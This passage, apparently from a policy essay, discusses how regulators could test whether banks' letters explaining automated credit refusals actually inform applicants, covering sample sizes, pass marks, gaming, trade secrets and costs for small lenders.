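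But the bank's letter should beat both the bare refusal and the placebic one. With 353 people per group, it has an 80% chance of beating each, but a little under 70% of beating both. Raising the chance of beating both to 80% takes about 440 people per group, or 1,320 in total.

A ten-point rise in correct answers also understates how many more people know the answer, because with two options, people who don't know will guess right half the time. If correct answers rise from 60% to 70%, the share of people who know the answer rises from about 20% to about 40%.

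The table shows invented results for a letter that passes.

| Measure | Bare refusal | Placebic letter | Actual letter | Pass mark for actual letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right change | 60% | 61% | 70% | At least 65%, and significantly above both other groups |
| Asked for a check when the data were wrong | 30% | 29% | 58% | |
| Asked for a check when the data were right | 30% | 30% | 28% | |
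| Difference | 0 points | −1 point | 30 points | At least 20 points |

The pass marks are judgements, and a regulator should adjust them after a pilot. It shouldn't set the first mark at 70%, because a letter that would lead 70% of all readers to the right answer would then fail about half the time by chance. With 440 people per group, the difference in the last row has a margin of error of about nine points.

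The testers should also plant errors in the model, such as making it penalise a forbidden input, and report those results separately. Readers will probably spot fewer of these errors. A letter for loan officers needs its own test. The testers should show officers the applicant's file and measure how well the officers can tell the system's right outputs from its wrong ones.

### Preparing for the test, and readers who differ

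Banks will design their letters to pass the test. This does little harm if informing people is the only reliable way to pass, so the testers, not the bank, should choose the cases and change them every year. They should draw the cases from the bank's real refusals, with personal details removed, and use the letters the bank actually sent. Otherwise a bank could write better letters for the test than it sends to applicants.

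A bank might also simplify its model to make its letters easier to understand. Willis counts simpler products as a benefit of comprehension rules. With a simpler credit model, applicants could predict decisions more easily, but the bank might misjudge more applicants.

A letter can pass the test on average even if some readers learn nothing from it. If 80% of confident readers choose the right change but only 55% of people who struggle with official letters do, a sample with equal numbers of both averages 67.5% and passes the 65% mark. The regulator could set a minimum for each group, but it would need about 440 weaker readers per letter to detect the same ten-point rise among them alone. It would cost less to recruit mainly people who find such letters difficult, on the assumption that a letter they understand will work for most others. That seems reasonable for wording, but experienced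 borrowers may want details that a very simple letter leaves out.

### Gaming, trade secrets and small lenders

Nannini's *Habemus a Right to an Explanation* offers a framework for working out who gains and loses from such rules. The framework, called "Transparency-Explainability Functionality and Tensions" (TEFT), lists the goals of three groups, the benefits they expect, the burdens of pursuing those goals, and what could go wrong if the groups succeed or fail.

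| Group | Goal | Cost of pursuing it | Risk if they succeed | Risk if they fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Providers and deployers | Stay competitive and protect secrets | Looking indifferent to people's rights | Fines and a bad reputation if harm occurs | Gaming, exposed secrets, more liability |
| Oversight bodies | Protect rights without stifling development | Hiring auditors and experts | Checks so heavy that they discourage development | No ability to judge explanations |
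| Affected people | Understand and contest decisions | Time and money to obtain and use explanations | Too much information to find what matters | No useful explanation and no way to use their rights |

TEFT doesn't determine how much weight each entry deserves, but it can keep a regulator from considering only one column. For example, a rule that required giving applicants every detail of the model would create risks for banks and could overwhelm applicants.

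The fear of gaming is justified in some cases. Anyone who reads the German loan card could borrow 100 marks, put them in a savings account for a week and apply again, without becoming any more likely to repay. But an input this easy to fake is a poor basis for lending once people know about it, and the bank would do better to replace it than to hide it. An applicant who pays off a debt because of a letter isn't gaming the system, since she has become a safer borrower. A standard could allow less detail for fraud detection, because criminals can learn from precise explanations.

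Explanation cards can also expose trade secrets. The German card reveals much of one branch of the decision tree, and a competitor that collected enough cards could reconstruct a small tree. The risk is lower with a complex model, where each card covers only a small region. Letters should therefore cover only the applicant's own case, and only auditors and supervisors should receive information about the whole model, as in the two reports that Bauer and colleagues propose. If a bank still wants to withhold something from an applicant, European law already lets an authority or court decide whether it may.

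A small lender may be unable to afford this. Paying each of the 1,320 participants £5 would cost £6,600, and designing the test, preparing the cases and hiring an auditor would probably cost much more. Many small lenders buy their scores from a provider, which could test one letter template for all its customers. A lender that used the template unchanged would need only an occasional check that it filled in the right facts. Lenders that build their own models or rewrite the template would have to run their own test, and the regulator could begin with the largest of them.
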